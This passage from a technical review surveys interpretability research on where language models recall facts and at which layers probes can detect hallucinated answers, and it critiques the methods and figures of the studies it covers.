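Third, attention extracts the answer. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the attention part of at least one layer wrote an update to the last token whose top-scoring word was the model's final answer. Feed-forward parts did so in 31.3%. The answer ranked only about 1,000th, on average, in the subject's hidden state, so attention was doing more than copying the most prominent fact about the subject. For the Space Needle, words about towers, tourism and Washington might rank highest in that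 hidden state, and attention would still have to select the city.

An attention head's own matrices linked the subject to the answer in about 30% of these extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J. So attention seems to hold part of the knowledge, which doesn't fit well with the view that feed-forward layers store facts and attention only moves them.

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest as evidence about models, since GPT-2 dates from 2019 and GPT-J from 2021. Their account has partly held up. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early feed-forward parts in GPT-type models but finds recall more concentrated in attention in models based on Qwen. The three steps may therefore be common, but the roles of attention and the feed-forward parts differ between models.

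### Why a successful edit does not locate a fact

If a fact sits in certain layers, an edit should work best there. Hase and colleagues checked this for 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they compared the result of causal tracing at a layer with the success of a ROME edit at the same layer. They measured success as the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{Paris}) - p_{\text{before}}(\text{Paris})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(\text{Paris})}$$

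The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, the default layer for editing GPT-J, so edits there worked slightly less well when tracing found more of the fact in that layer. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages overstate how much the choice of layer matters. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from the last layer. This weakens the original inference as much as the missing correlation does, because if an edit succeeds at nearly every layer, its success at layer 6 is weak evidence of where the fact was stored before. Edits probably succeed at so many layers because each layer adds to the running vector, so an edit can write "Paris"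 strongly enough to outweigh "Seattle" without changing whatever supplied "Seattle".

Hase and colleagues also found that averages hide differences between facts. ROME and a related method edit layers in the 4–9 range in GPT-J, but for many facts the tracing effect peaked in layers 1–3 or 16–20. A claim like "the model stores facts in layer 15" is therefore a loose summary, even for models where editing layer 15 works. These findings don't refute causal tracing as a measure of which states can restore an answer.

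### Too little knowledge or the wrong choice

The studies described so far examined correct answers. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) asked which step fails when the answer is wrong. They gave short factual prompts, each with a single correct answer, to Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 tuned to follow instructions.

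To sort the errors, they applied early exit to the feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token. If the correct answer never ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary at any layer (the top 320 tokens for Llama 2), they called the error an enrichment failure, meaning the model had not retrieved enough about the subject. If the correct answer did reach the top 1% but the model still output something else, they called it an extraction failure. For example, it would be an extraction failure if "Seattle" ranked 50th at some layer while the model processed "Needle", but the model then output "Toronto".

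| | Llama 2 | Pythia | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered correctly | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Errors from too little subject knowledge | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Errors from wrong selection | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J has so many enrichment failures because it lacks general knowledge. This explanation fits poorly with the first row, where GPT-J does slightly better than Pythia. The exact shares are also doubtful, because the 1% cut-off is arbitrary and early exit is least reliable in early layers.

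Enrichment failures, by definition, show less of the correct answer in the feed-forward outputs. The independent evidence comes from a reversed form of causal tracing. Yu and colleagues added noise to the subject until the model became less likely to give its false answer, then put back single outputs from the original run to see which restored the error. In enrichment failures, these were mostly feed-forward outputs in lower layers, at the subject. In extraction failures, they were mostly attention outputs in upper layers, just before the answer.

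The false answer also survived noise less often in extraction failures (45% of samples) than in enrichment failures (86%). This would make sense if a model that has already retrieved "Seattle" needs only a small change to choose it. The second external sign, the model's uncertainty, is less convincing. The paper says that models are less certain when they lack knowledge of the subject, but average entropy, which is higher when a model is less certain, was slightly lower for enrichment failures (4.54) than for extraction failures (4.76).

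By asking the same question repeatedly, Simhi and colleagues drew a similar division between lacking a fact and failing to produce it. But nobody has shown that the two methods would sort the same errors the same way. For example, a fact could rank in the top 1% at the subject even if the model never produces it under any wording.

As a practical test, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the models to retrieve more of the correct answer in the feed-forward parts and to favour it over the false one in attention. Llama 2 then correctly answered 47.6% of reworded versions of Google users' questions that it had previously got wrong, compared with 41.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. The gain was about nine points in each of the other two models. The method is useful, but given the finding about editing, a successful repair is weak evidence of where the fault was.

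### The same fact, asked two ways

*On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2024) examines facts that a model got right with one wording and wrong with another. Using the same fact for both avoids confusing the failure with the difficulty of the question, which happens when an easy fact is compared with an obscure one. For example, Llama-2-7B-chat correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with mathematics, but completed "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is" with "not clear from the provided biographical information".

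They followed the candidate answers through all 32 layers at the last token, using early exit and a refined version, the tuned lens. The tuned lens adds a small trained correction at each layer to pick up information that the last layer's matrix would miss. In successful runs, the correct answer mostly emerged around layer 20 (63% relative depth) and stayed. In failed runs, it usually didn't emerge at all. On average across relations, at the layer where it did best, the correct answer ranked first in 31% of failed runs versus 78% of successful ones. It was in the top five in 57% of failed runs. In a minority of failed runs, the correct answer rose around layer 20 and later layers pushed it down again.

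Wrong outputs, by contrast, were visible before layer 20 with the tuned lens but only in the last two layers with plain early exit. Jiang and colleagues interpret these outputs as guesses that the model carries forward from shallow layers without putting them through the extraction step.

Part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. Only about half of the roughly 200 errors sorted by hand named a wrong entity. The others were irrelevant text or admissions of uncertainty, like the reply about Isaac Barrow. Such a reply begins with "not", a common word that can follow "It is" in almost any context, so a shallow layer can predict it without recalling a fact. Most definitions of hallucination also exclude admissions of uncertainty. The curves would be easier to interpret if they covered only wrong names.

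Jiang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both studied Llama 2. One study found that the model had the answer available at the subject in 78% of its errors, and the other found that the answer usually failed to appear at the last token. Both findings would hold if the model failed to move the answer from the subject to the last token, at about the depth where that transfer normally happens. This is an inference, because the studies used different question sets.

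Two studies disagree about which part of the upper layers causes false answers. Yu and colleagues attribute them mainly to attention, while Jiang and colleagues found that feed-forward parts near the end of the model did more than attention did to suppress the correct answer and promote the wrong one. Much of this disagreement comes from how the studies were designed. Yu and colleagues measured feed-forward effects only at the subject and attention effects only at the last token, so they could not have found a late-layer feed-forward effect at the last token.

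Wrong answers tend to settle in later layers than correct ones, but the correlation is usually too weak for this to be a good way to single them out. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) used the tuned lens on five models, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-Nemo-Instruct, and correlated wrong answers with the layer at which the model committed to its prediction. The correlation was positive in 97% of cases but below 0.3 in 80% of cases, and a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation. This doesn't contradict Jiang and colleagues' finding that wrong outputs can be visible early, because an answer can be visible early and still settle late.

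### Recognising a name

A model that knows nothing about a subject could still avoid a false answer by declining to give one. For that, it needs some internal sign of whether it knows the subject. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for such a sign in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. Their tool was the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands:

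$$h \approx \sum_j a_j\, d_j + b$$

For each token, most activations *a<sub>j</sub>* are zero. The directions *d<sub>j</sub>* with nonzero activations, called features, often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a grammatical role.

Ferrando and colleagues asked models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. Then they looked for features active on one group but not the other. A feature's separation score is the difference between how often it is active on each group, so a feature active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones scores 0.85. One feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", another on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and both worked across all four types of entity. In the smaller Gemma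 2 model, which has 26 layers, the scores rose until about layer 9, 35% of the way through the model, and then levelled off. Llama 3.1 8B had similar features.

Ferrando and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these features, by adding a multiple of one feature's direction to the hidden state:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha\, d_j$$

Turning up the "unknown" feature made the chat version of the smaller model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Turning up the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly and led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. Random features added at the same strength served as a control. The additions were large, about twice the length of the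 hidden state. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

In the smaller model, certain heads in layers 18 and 20 extract attributes from the subject, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. In this experiment, turning up the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to known names. If the model wrongly marks a known name as unknown at layer 9, these heads could therefore fail to extract its attributes.

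Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Features for declining to answer are active by default when a user asks a question. Features for known entities suppress those default features, so the model answers a question about Michael Jordan but declines one about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers artificially changed the activity of these features, the model made up a sport for Batkin.

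The mechanism could explain why a model sometimes gives a false answer about a person whose name it recognises, when it can't recall the particular fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known one that he did not write. His name was apparently familiar enough to switch off the default refusal, even though the model could not recall a suitable paper. The Anthropic study provides less evidence about which layers hold this mechanism than about how it works. The best evidence on depth is still the peak near the first third of Gemma 2.

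### Extra concepts and unfaithful summaries

Some hallucinations, such as unfaithful summaries, are not failures to recall a fact. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) connect such errors to how a model handles confusing input. They also used sparse autoencoders, whose features they call concepts.

In one experiment, Suresh and colleagues shuffled the words of ordinary texts and counted the active concepts in each layer of Pythia-160m, a small model with 12 layers. The shuffled text activated more concepts than the original, even though it means less, with a peak of 81 additional concepts at layer 9. Shuffling longer chunks, such as blocks of 30 words, had a smaller effect. They place the peak in the middle layers, although layer 9 is 75% of the way through the model. They suggest that the model imposes familiar structure on input that has little of its own.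 Shuffling also puts unrelated words next to each other, so the additional concepts may partly be an accurate representation of the mixed-up text.

In another experiment, Gemma 2B-IT, an 18-layer model, summarised 1,006 articles, and a separate model rated each summary from 0 (faithful) to 1 (unfaithful). Suresh and colleagues predicted these ratings from the concepts that the article had activated before Gemma began writing. Of the five layers they tested, layer 11 (61% relative depth) gave the best predictions and the last layer had no predictive value. Concepts at layer 11 accounted for 27% of the variation in ratings and correctly predicted whether a rating would be above or below the median in 73% of cases.

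They then switched off the ten concepts at layer 11 most closely associated with unfaithful summaries. The average rating of the 252 worst summaries fell from 0.91 to 0.72. Some of this drop might have happened anyway, because the researchers had selected these summaries for their extreme ratings, and any disturbance that made the model write a different summary would tend to lower the average.

The two experiments used different models and different input, and neither scrambled the articles. Combining their results suggests that confusing input causes unfaithful summaries by activating stray concepts, but this is a hypothesis. The layer 11 result does not depend on this hypothesis, but it concerns how a model reads a long text, and the relevant concepts might simply mark articles that are hard to summarise.

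### Early wrong answers in an audio model

The most direct recent measurement of which layers wrong answers form in comes from a model that processes sound, so it may not apply to text-only models. In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-Omni, whose language part has 48 layers, multiple-choice questions about audio clips. The model answered first from the sound itself and then from only its own written caption of the sound. In one case, it recognised a lion from its roar but answered "wolf" from the caption.

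Fan and colleagues used early exit on 73 clips with this pattern to find the depth at which the wrong concept first became dominant in the caption run. The median was 12% of the model's depth, and 59% of the wrong answers had formed by 20%. They conclude that such errors usually form early and are not corrected in later layers.

These errors are a special case because the caption had left out the decisive detail. The model had nothing to recall and could only guess, and a guess can form early. Early exit is also noisy at this depth. In another test in the same study, the correct option ranked first in early-layer readouts about as often when the clip was silent (38%) as when it was real (41%). An option can evidently score highest in these layers for reasons unrelated to the clip.

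### One depth or several?

In text models, recall can fail at several depths. A model can retrieve too little about the subject in its lower layers, misclassify a name as familiar or unfamiliar around a third of the way through, fail to bring the answer to the last token at around 60% of its depth, or suppress a correct answer near the final layer. The evidence for the first and third faults is fairly good, since studies using different methods reach similar conclusions. The evidence for late suppression is weaker because it comes mainly from one study, which tested one model and counted admissions of uncertainty as errors.

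Layer numbers alone also don't identify these faults, because different tokens in the same layer can be at different stages of recall. At layer 10, a model may be adding facts to the hidden state of "Needle" while the hidden state of "downtown" contains nothing about Seattle yet. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) group features by the tasks that activate them rather than by depth, and link hallucination to disruptions among these groups. One group, which responds to contradictions, has features in layers 4 to 7, 11, 13 and 15.

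The faults are also linked. If the lower layers never retrieve "Seattle", the upper layers cannot select it, and Yu and colleagues found weak selection in both of their groups of errors. An early fault will therefore usually be visible in the later layers, at the last token, where the correct answer fails to appear. This makes the later layers a sensible place to look for signs of false answers, whichever layer caused them.

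## At which layers can a false answer be detected?

A detector can flag a false answer without identifying the fault that caused it, because it only needs some difference between the hidden states behind true answers and those behind false ones. Most such detectors are probes, and researchers train them much as they train probes for word class. The main difference is that each model needs its own labelled answers, because models make different mistakes, whereas a linguist can label "parcel" as a noun once and use that label with every model.

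### Building a probe for false answers

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, worked with four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Mistral and Llama 3 families. Their procedure had five steps:

1. Each model answered thousands of questions in its own words. Asked for the capital of Connecticut, it might write "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city".
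2. For most question sets, a program labelled an answer correct if it contained the right answer before any wrong one. The researchers left out refusals.
3. They chose a token and a layer. An answer of 20 tokens has 640 hidden states in a 32-layer model, and the probe reads only one of them. For each token position, they kept the layer that did best on a validation set, a fifth of the training questions that they had put aside.
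4. They trained a linear probe on the vectors from that token and layer. They used the output of the layer's feed-forward part, after early tests showed no significant difference from the running vector.
5. They tested the probe on new questions and scored it by AUROC.

The labels used to train a probe are easy to get wrong. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) had Llama 2 answer questions about short passages, some of which do not contain the answer. Their program first searched the model's text for the correct answer. If the search failed, it compared the meaning of the two answers, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and accepted a score of 0.72 or higher. Both checks can fail. For example, the first would accept "Hartford is not the capital" when the correct answer is "Hartford".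 The researchers therefore had a second model judge whether the passage supported each answer, and trained their probes on those judgments. Probes trained this way learn to predict the second model's judgments, including the wrong ones.

Picking the best layer by its test score can also inflate that score. If the probes at all 32 layers had a true AUROC of 0.80, and chance shifted each measured score independently by about 0.03, the highest score would be around 0.86. The real inflation is smaller because the scores of neighbouring layers tend to rise and fall together. Choosing the layer on a separate validation set prevents this inflation.

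### True and false statements in 2023

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built a widely copied early probe of this kind in 2023, using ready-made true and false statements instead of a model's own answers. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they trained a small neural network on the hidden states of Llama 2-7b and OPT-6.7b, an older model from Meta. They trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth, so it could not succeed by memorising topic-specific facts. Both models have 32 layers, and they compared layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32. Layer 16 is at 50% relative depth, so the comparison could not have shown that a layer in the first half worked better.

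Researchers still use this method. *LUMOS* (2026) applies it to questions with four options by attaching each option to the question, scoring the last token and picking the highest-scoring option. It chooses the layer by searching on a separate development set. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) stays closer to the original method and reports the best of six layers for each model and probe.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used an intervention to choose which layer to study. They gave Llama 2 13B the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked whether it was true. They then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", copied single hidden states from that run into the first one, and measured how far the model's answer moved from "FALSE" toward "TRUE". Three groups of hidden states had a large effect: those at the city's name, those at the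 end of the prompt, where the model answers, and those at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. They took the last group to represent whether the statement is true.

They read the full stop at layer 15 of 40 (38% relative depth), the last layer at which this group had its effect. Later papers could easily mistake this for the layer where a probe scored highest. The results looked similar across a broad range of middle layers.

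Their simplest probe uses the difference between the average hidden state of true statements and that of false ones:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}, \qquad p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\theta \cdot h)$$

where *h* is the hidden state after subtracting the overall average. To find out whether the model uses this direction, they added θ to the hidden states of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. If *D* is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", the effect on false statements is

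$$\frac{D_{\text{false, after}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and 1 means the model now treats false statements like true ones. Marks and Tegmark found the direction θ from statements about cities and their negations, then tested it on statements about Spanish words. In Llama 2 13B, the effect was 0.85 for false statements and 0.97 for true ones. A logistic regression probe classified the statements about as well, but its direction had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52.

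This is stronger evidence that the model uses what the probe detects than exists for most hallucination probes. But in the same test, a direction that separates likely from unlikely text, derived from nonfactual text, had effects of 0.70 and 0.54. The model may therefore be relying partly on plausibility. Researchers also disagree about whether such probes track truth at all.

The direction from false to true also changed with depth in Llama 2 13B. In early layers, the direction for plain statements about cities was opposite to the one for negated statements. The two were at right angles in the layers after that and lined up in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent something like a close association between "Paris" and "France", which is present in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" even though only the first is true. A probe trained on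 plain statements in those early layers would get the negated ones wrong. True and false statements that join two claims also became separable in later layers than simple ones did.

### Reading the answer itself

A chatbot's answer is usually longer than "Paris is in France", and much of it has nothing to do with whether it is right. In the answer about Connecticut, "Hartford" determines that and "an iconic city" does not. Orgad and colleagues called the tokens that determine correctness the exact answer and compared them with the positions that earlier studies had used. These are the AUROCs for the version of Mistral-7B tuned to follow instructions:

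| Signal | Trivia | Whom a pronoun refers to | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last token of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the whole answer | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| No probe, lowest token score in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

Probing at the exact answer instead of at the end of the whole answer gains 10 to 18 points here, but the gain can be smaller. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, it raised the trivia score only from 0.81 to 0.83. For the base version of Mistral, a method that needs no training, taking the lowest probability among the exact answer's tokens, detected wrong trivia answers as well as the probe did (0.85 against 0.84).

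Orgad and colleagues found that the signal for detecting a false answer was strong right after the question, weakened as the model wrote, peaked at the words that stated the exact answer and rose again a little towards the end. Middle to later layers usually gave the best results, but the paper shows results by layer only in heat maps and doesn't name a single best layer.

The method for locating the exact answer may have helped the probe slightly. For open questions, a program located correct answers by matching them to the known solution, while a language model had to extract the wrong ones. If the two methods drew the boundaries differently, for instance by including a title or a full stop, the probe could have used that difference. A detector in real use would not have the solution, so it would need the language model every time. In a check on 1,000 trivia questions, the four models successfully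 extracted their own exact answers 95–99% of the time.

The larger problem is that probes often transfer poorly to other datasets. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. Most scores were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence of a general signal of truth because the scoring was generous. They counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, since a reversed signal is still a signal, and used the best token and layer for the test dataset. Even so, the transferred probes rarely beat the lowest token score in the exact answer, which can be calculated without a probe. Transfer worked better between similar tasks, such as two sets of factual questions or two sets that require common sense. Some transfer from trivia to arithmetic remains unexplained.

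Preiß's layer-weighting detector also failed to generalize across benchmarks. After he tried 130 variants, it reached an F1 of up to 0.82 on one benchmark and on average beat his versions of earlier probes. A variant meant to mark false passages within a text reached an accuracy of up to 96% but did not locate them precisely, probably because so little of the text was false.

Orgad and colleagues also used their probe to choose among 30 answers a model gave to the same question. Asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once. The probe picked Blaenavon, the correct answer. On trivia, this raised the accuracy of the instruction-tuned Mistral from 63% to 71%, compared with 67% for taking the most common answer. In the base version, the probe did not help (62%, against 65% for the most common answer). In some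 models, but not all, the hidden states evidently contain signs of the right answer that the usual output does not reflect.

### Near-perfect scores on supplied answers

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports much higher scores. Quantized models store their learned numbers with less precision, here in 4 bits each, so they fit on a cheap graphics card. Aiersilan tested three of them on up to 400 items per dataset. The table gives the AUROC of the best linear probe, with its layer and relative depth.

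| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | Mistral-7B (32 layers) | Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite plausible errors | 0.914, layer 13 (41%) | 0.904, layer 16 (50%) | 0.915, layer 19 (68%) |
| HaluEval, questions with a supporting text | 0.998, layer 15 (47%) | 0.998, layer 18 (56%) | 0.997, layer 19 (68%) |
| FEVER, claims checked against Wikipedia | 0.955, layer 17 (53%) | 0.960, layer 14 (44%) | 0.921, layer 20 (71%) |
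| Synthetic facts | 1.000, layer 32 (100%) | 0.998, layer 18 (56%) | 1.000, layer 17 (61%) |

Outside the synthetic facts, Aiersilan reports that detection peaks at layers 13 to 18 for Llama and Mistral (41–56% of the model's depth) and at layers 19 to 25 for Qwen (68–89%). The "mid-layer" in the paper's title fits Llama and Mistral but not Qwen. The 89% comes from a single result, in which a small neural network scored 0.998 at layer 25 while the linear probe scored 0.997 at layer 19. Without that result, Qwen's range is 68–75%.

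The benchmarks, rather than the three models, supplied the answers in this study, usually one true and one false for the same question, and the probe read the last token of each. This makes the task easier, partly because a GPT-type model wrote the false answers in HaluEval, and the probe might recognise their style or length. One HaluEval result is consistent with this. A measure of how widely the last token spreads its attention in the first layer separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.87–0.94. Aiersilan's explanation is that attention concentrates on the relevant words when the supporting text backs the answer. But longer false answers would have a similar effect, because attention also tends to spread more widely when there are more tokens, and the study lists no test of length.

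The perfect scores on synthetic facts mean even less. The dataset has 200 true items, but the facts came from lists with only 78 entries (30 countries, 20 chemical elements, 20 literary works and 8 planets). Unless the wording varied, many statements must be repeated, some in both the training and the test data. The other datasets may have a milder form of this problem, because Aiersilan balanced true and false items when splitting the data but does not mention keeping the two answers to each question together. A test set of 80 items, a fifth of 400, is also too small to tell neighbouring layers apart, and Aiersilan appears to have chosen the best layer by its score on the same test data.

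The competing methods' weak scores also follow from the design. These methods draw several new answers to a question and measure how much those answers disagree, without using the supplied answer. For a question about Connecticut, they therefore give "Hartford" and "Boston" the same score. If every question has one true and one false answer, the expected AUROC is exactly 0.5, and the methods scored between 0.43 and 0.54. Aiersilan acknowledges that this reflects the protocol and not the methods, and expects them to do better when tested on a model's own answers.

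### All layers at once

Instead of searching for the best layer, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, use every layer. They train a probe on one attention head in each layer, at the last token of the prompt, and average the scores *L<sub>ℓ</sub>* that the probes give before the sigmoid function:

$$\bar{L} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\ell=0}^{m-1} L_\ell$$

A simplified case illustrates why this could help. Suppose that each of *m* layers separates true from false equally well, with equally large errors, and that the errors of any two layers have a correlation of ρ. Averaging keeps the gap between true and false the same and multiplies the variance of the errors by

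$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}$$

If the errors of 32 layers have a correlation of 0.8, averaging across the layers multiplies the variance of the error by 0.806, so the ratio of signal to noise rises by about 11%. Averaging would not help if all the layers made the same errors. Guo and colleagues found that the ratio rose by 3–27% compared with the best single layer, which they chose on the training data. The average did better than that layer in all 18 combinations of six models and three sets of true and false statements, with a mean AUROC of 0.897 against 0.875. Learning a separate weight for each layer did not improve the mean AUROC further (0.896).

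Even within one model, there is evidently no single best depth for detecting falsehood. In Llama-3.1-8B, Guo and colleagues found the best single layer at 44%, 69% or 91% relative depth, depending on which set of statements they used. For one set in Qwen2.5-7B, they selected the best layer separately on five overlapping parts of the data and got five different layers.

For the TruthfulQA questions, Guo and colleagues had the models write their own answers, which GPT-5.4 judged. The averaged score reached an AUROC of only 0.71–0.81, compared with 0.81–0.99 on the ready-made statements. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.71, whereas Aiersilan's probe scored 0.91 on supplied answers to questions from the same benchmark. These two scores are not fully comparable, because Guo and colleagues take their reading before the model begins to answer and so have to predict an error it has not yet made. Still,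 the lower score is a reason not to expect results above 0.9 from a probe on a chatbot's own answers.

### A late layer and a second model

Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, place their probe at 95% of the model's depth by default, or layer 26 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. The probe scores every token to detect invented names, dates and citations in long answers. On one set of such answers, they report an AUROC of 0.953 with a small neural network as the probe and 0.902 with a linear probe.

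The case for such a late layer is weak. Liang and Wang argue that higher layers have more abstract meaning, but they also write that deep layers adapt to predicting the next word and lose information about other tasks. Their automatic search selected layer 22 of 32 (69%) for Llama-3.1-8B and "layer 29" for Qwen2.5-7B, which has only 28 layers. The reported AUROC and accuracy are also identical in every row for a probe, so at least one of the two columns is probably wrong.

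*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) tests a probe for faithfulness hallucinations, which are statements that a supplied text does not support. A second model, the observer, reads the finished response, and the probe uses the average of the observer's hidden states over all tokens of the response. Because the method doesn't need the hidden states of the model that wrote the response, it also works for models without public weights. Trained on 15,090 human-annotated responses, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.879–0.894 with four different observers. Asking the same observers directly whether the response contained anything unsupported gave an AUROC of 0.418–0.728.

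The six models that generated the responses hallucinated at very different rates, from 9% for GPT-4 to 56% for Mistral-7B. A probe can therefore raise its score somewhat just by detecting which responses came from the weaker models. The best probe's score fell from 0.894 to 0.857 when it was measured separately for each model and then averaged. Response length explains little of the result, since the score was still 0.881 when Rathmayr and colleagues compared only responses of similar length. Removing one model's responses from the training data lowered the score by at most about 0.02.

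The best layer for each observer was 50–58% of the way through the model, and the last layer was 0.05–0.08 worse. But Rathmayr and colleagues searched only the upper half of each model, and for Llama 3.1 8B the best layer was the lowest one they tried, so an even lower layer might have done better.

### Why the best layer moves

| Study | Model | Text under test | Token | Best relative depth | AUROC |
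|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | Llama 2 13B | Ready-made statements | Full stop | 38%, chosen by intervention | (over 95% accuracy on Spanish words) |
| Orgad and colleagues | Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | Own trivia answers | Last of the exact answer | Middle to later | 0.85 |
| Aiersilan | Llama-3.1-8B | Supplied answers and claims | Last | 41–53% | 0.91–1.00 |
| Aiersilan | Mistral-7B | Supplied answers and claims | Last | 44–56% | 0.90–1.00 |
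| Aiersilan | Qwen2.5-7B | Supplied answers and claims | Last | 68–71% | 0.92–1.00 |
| Liang and Wang | Qwen2.5-7B | Names, dates and citations in own long answers | Every token | 93%, set in advance | 0.95 |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Ready-made statements | Last of the prompt | 44–91% | 0.82–0.96 |
| Guo and colleagues | Six models | Own TruthfulQA answers | Last of the prompt | All layers averaged | 0.71–0.81 |
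| Rathmayr and colleagues | Four observers | Other models' responses | Average over the response | 50–58% | 0.88–0.89 |

Aiersilan's rows give linear probe results and exclude the synthetic facts. The row for single layers in Llama-3.1-8B gives each layer's score, not an average.

Some of the variation in which layer scores best is an accident of measurement. In Llama-3.1-8B, Aiersilan's probe scored about 0.998 on HaluEval at every layer from roughly 12 to 24, so the best layer could fall at 38% or 75% relative depth without a meaningful difference. Aiersilan estimates that using one fixed layer per model would lower AUROC by at most 0.02. Comparing only the best layers therefore exaggerates the differences between studies.

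The choice of token matters because the same position can contain different information in different experiments. When a model is about to answer, the last token of the prompt can reflect whether the model has recalled a fact, so a probe there can predict an error. Rathmayr and colleagues probed the last token before the response in their observers and got 0.52, hardly better than guessing. That was to be expected, since the observer had not yet processed the response and had no answer of its own to generate. In the tests with ready-made statements, by contrast, the last token of the prompt comes after the whole statement.

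The task also affects where a false answer can be detected. Recognising that "Paris" and "Germany" don't belong together may take fewer layers than working out a negation or comparing a summary with a long article. In Llama 2 13B, true and false joined statements separate at later layers, which supports this, but nobody has systematically varied difficulty while keeping the model, the token and the type of probe the same. It is not known why Qwen peaks later than Llama and Mistral in Aiersilan's study.

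The last layer is seldom the best one for detecting a false answer, though it loses only part of the signal. In the observers, probes on the last layer scored 0.67–0.74, compared with 0.73–0.80 on the best layers, and Aiersilan's curves decline only slightly at the end. The last layer probably does worse because its hidden state has to produce the next token, as with the sense of "bank" in Llama 2. After "Hartford", that token may be a comma, whether or not Hartford is the right answer. None of these studies tested this explanation. A test could compare true and false answers that the model continues with the same token. If the last layer still did worse than the middle ones, the need to predict different next tokens could not be the whole reason.

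## Are the layers that reveal false answers the layers that carry meaning?

Both sets of layers are often in the middle of the model. In DeepSeek-V3, the hidden states of paraphrases are most alike in the central layers, and probes for false answers usually work best in the middle layers or later. But Aiersilan puts the best layers for these probes at 40–90% of a model's depth, and a band that wide will overlap with many others by chance. To test the link properly, researchers have to find the layers that carry meaning without using true/false labels, then check whether false answers are easiest to detect in those layers of the same model.

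Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, come closest to this. They train a probe for false answers at the layer where the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states reaches its first peak, because they expect the model to represent abstract meaning there.

### Estimating intrinsic dimension

Locating a train in space takes three coordinates, but if you know the route of its winding track, you need only one number, the distance along the track. The train's positions therefore have an intrinsic dimension of 1. Similarly, a hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries, but far fewer independent directions can describe how the hidden states of real texts differ.

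Wang and colleagues estimate this number from nearest neighbours. For each of *N* hidden states, the method measures the distance *r*<sub>1</sub> to the closest other hidden state and the distance *r*<sub>2</sub> to the second closest. On a line, doubling the distance from a point takes in about twice as many neighbours. In ten dimensions it takes in about a thousand times as many, so the second neighbour is usually only slightly farther away than the first. If the points are evenly spread around each hidden state, the ratio μ = *r*<sub>2</sub>/*r*<sub>1</sub> has the density

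$$f(\mu) = d\,\mu^{-(d+1)}, \qquad \mu \ge 1$$

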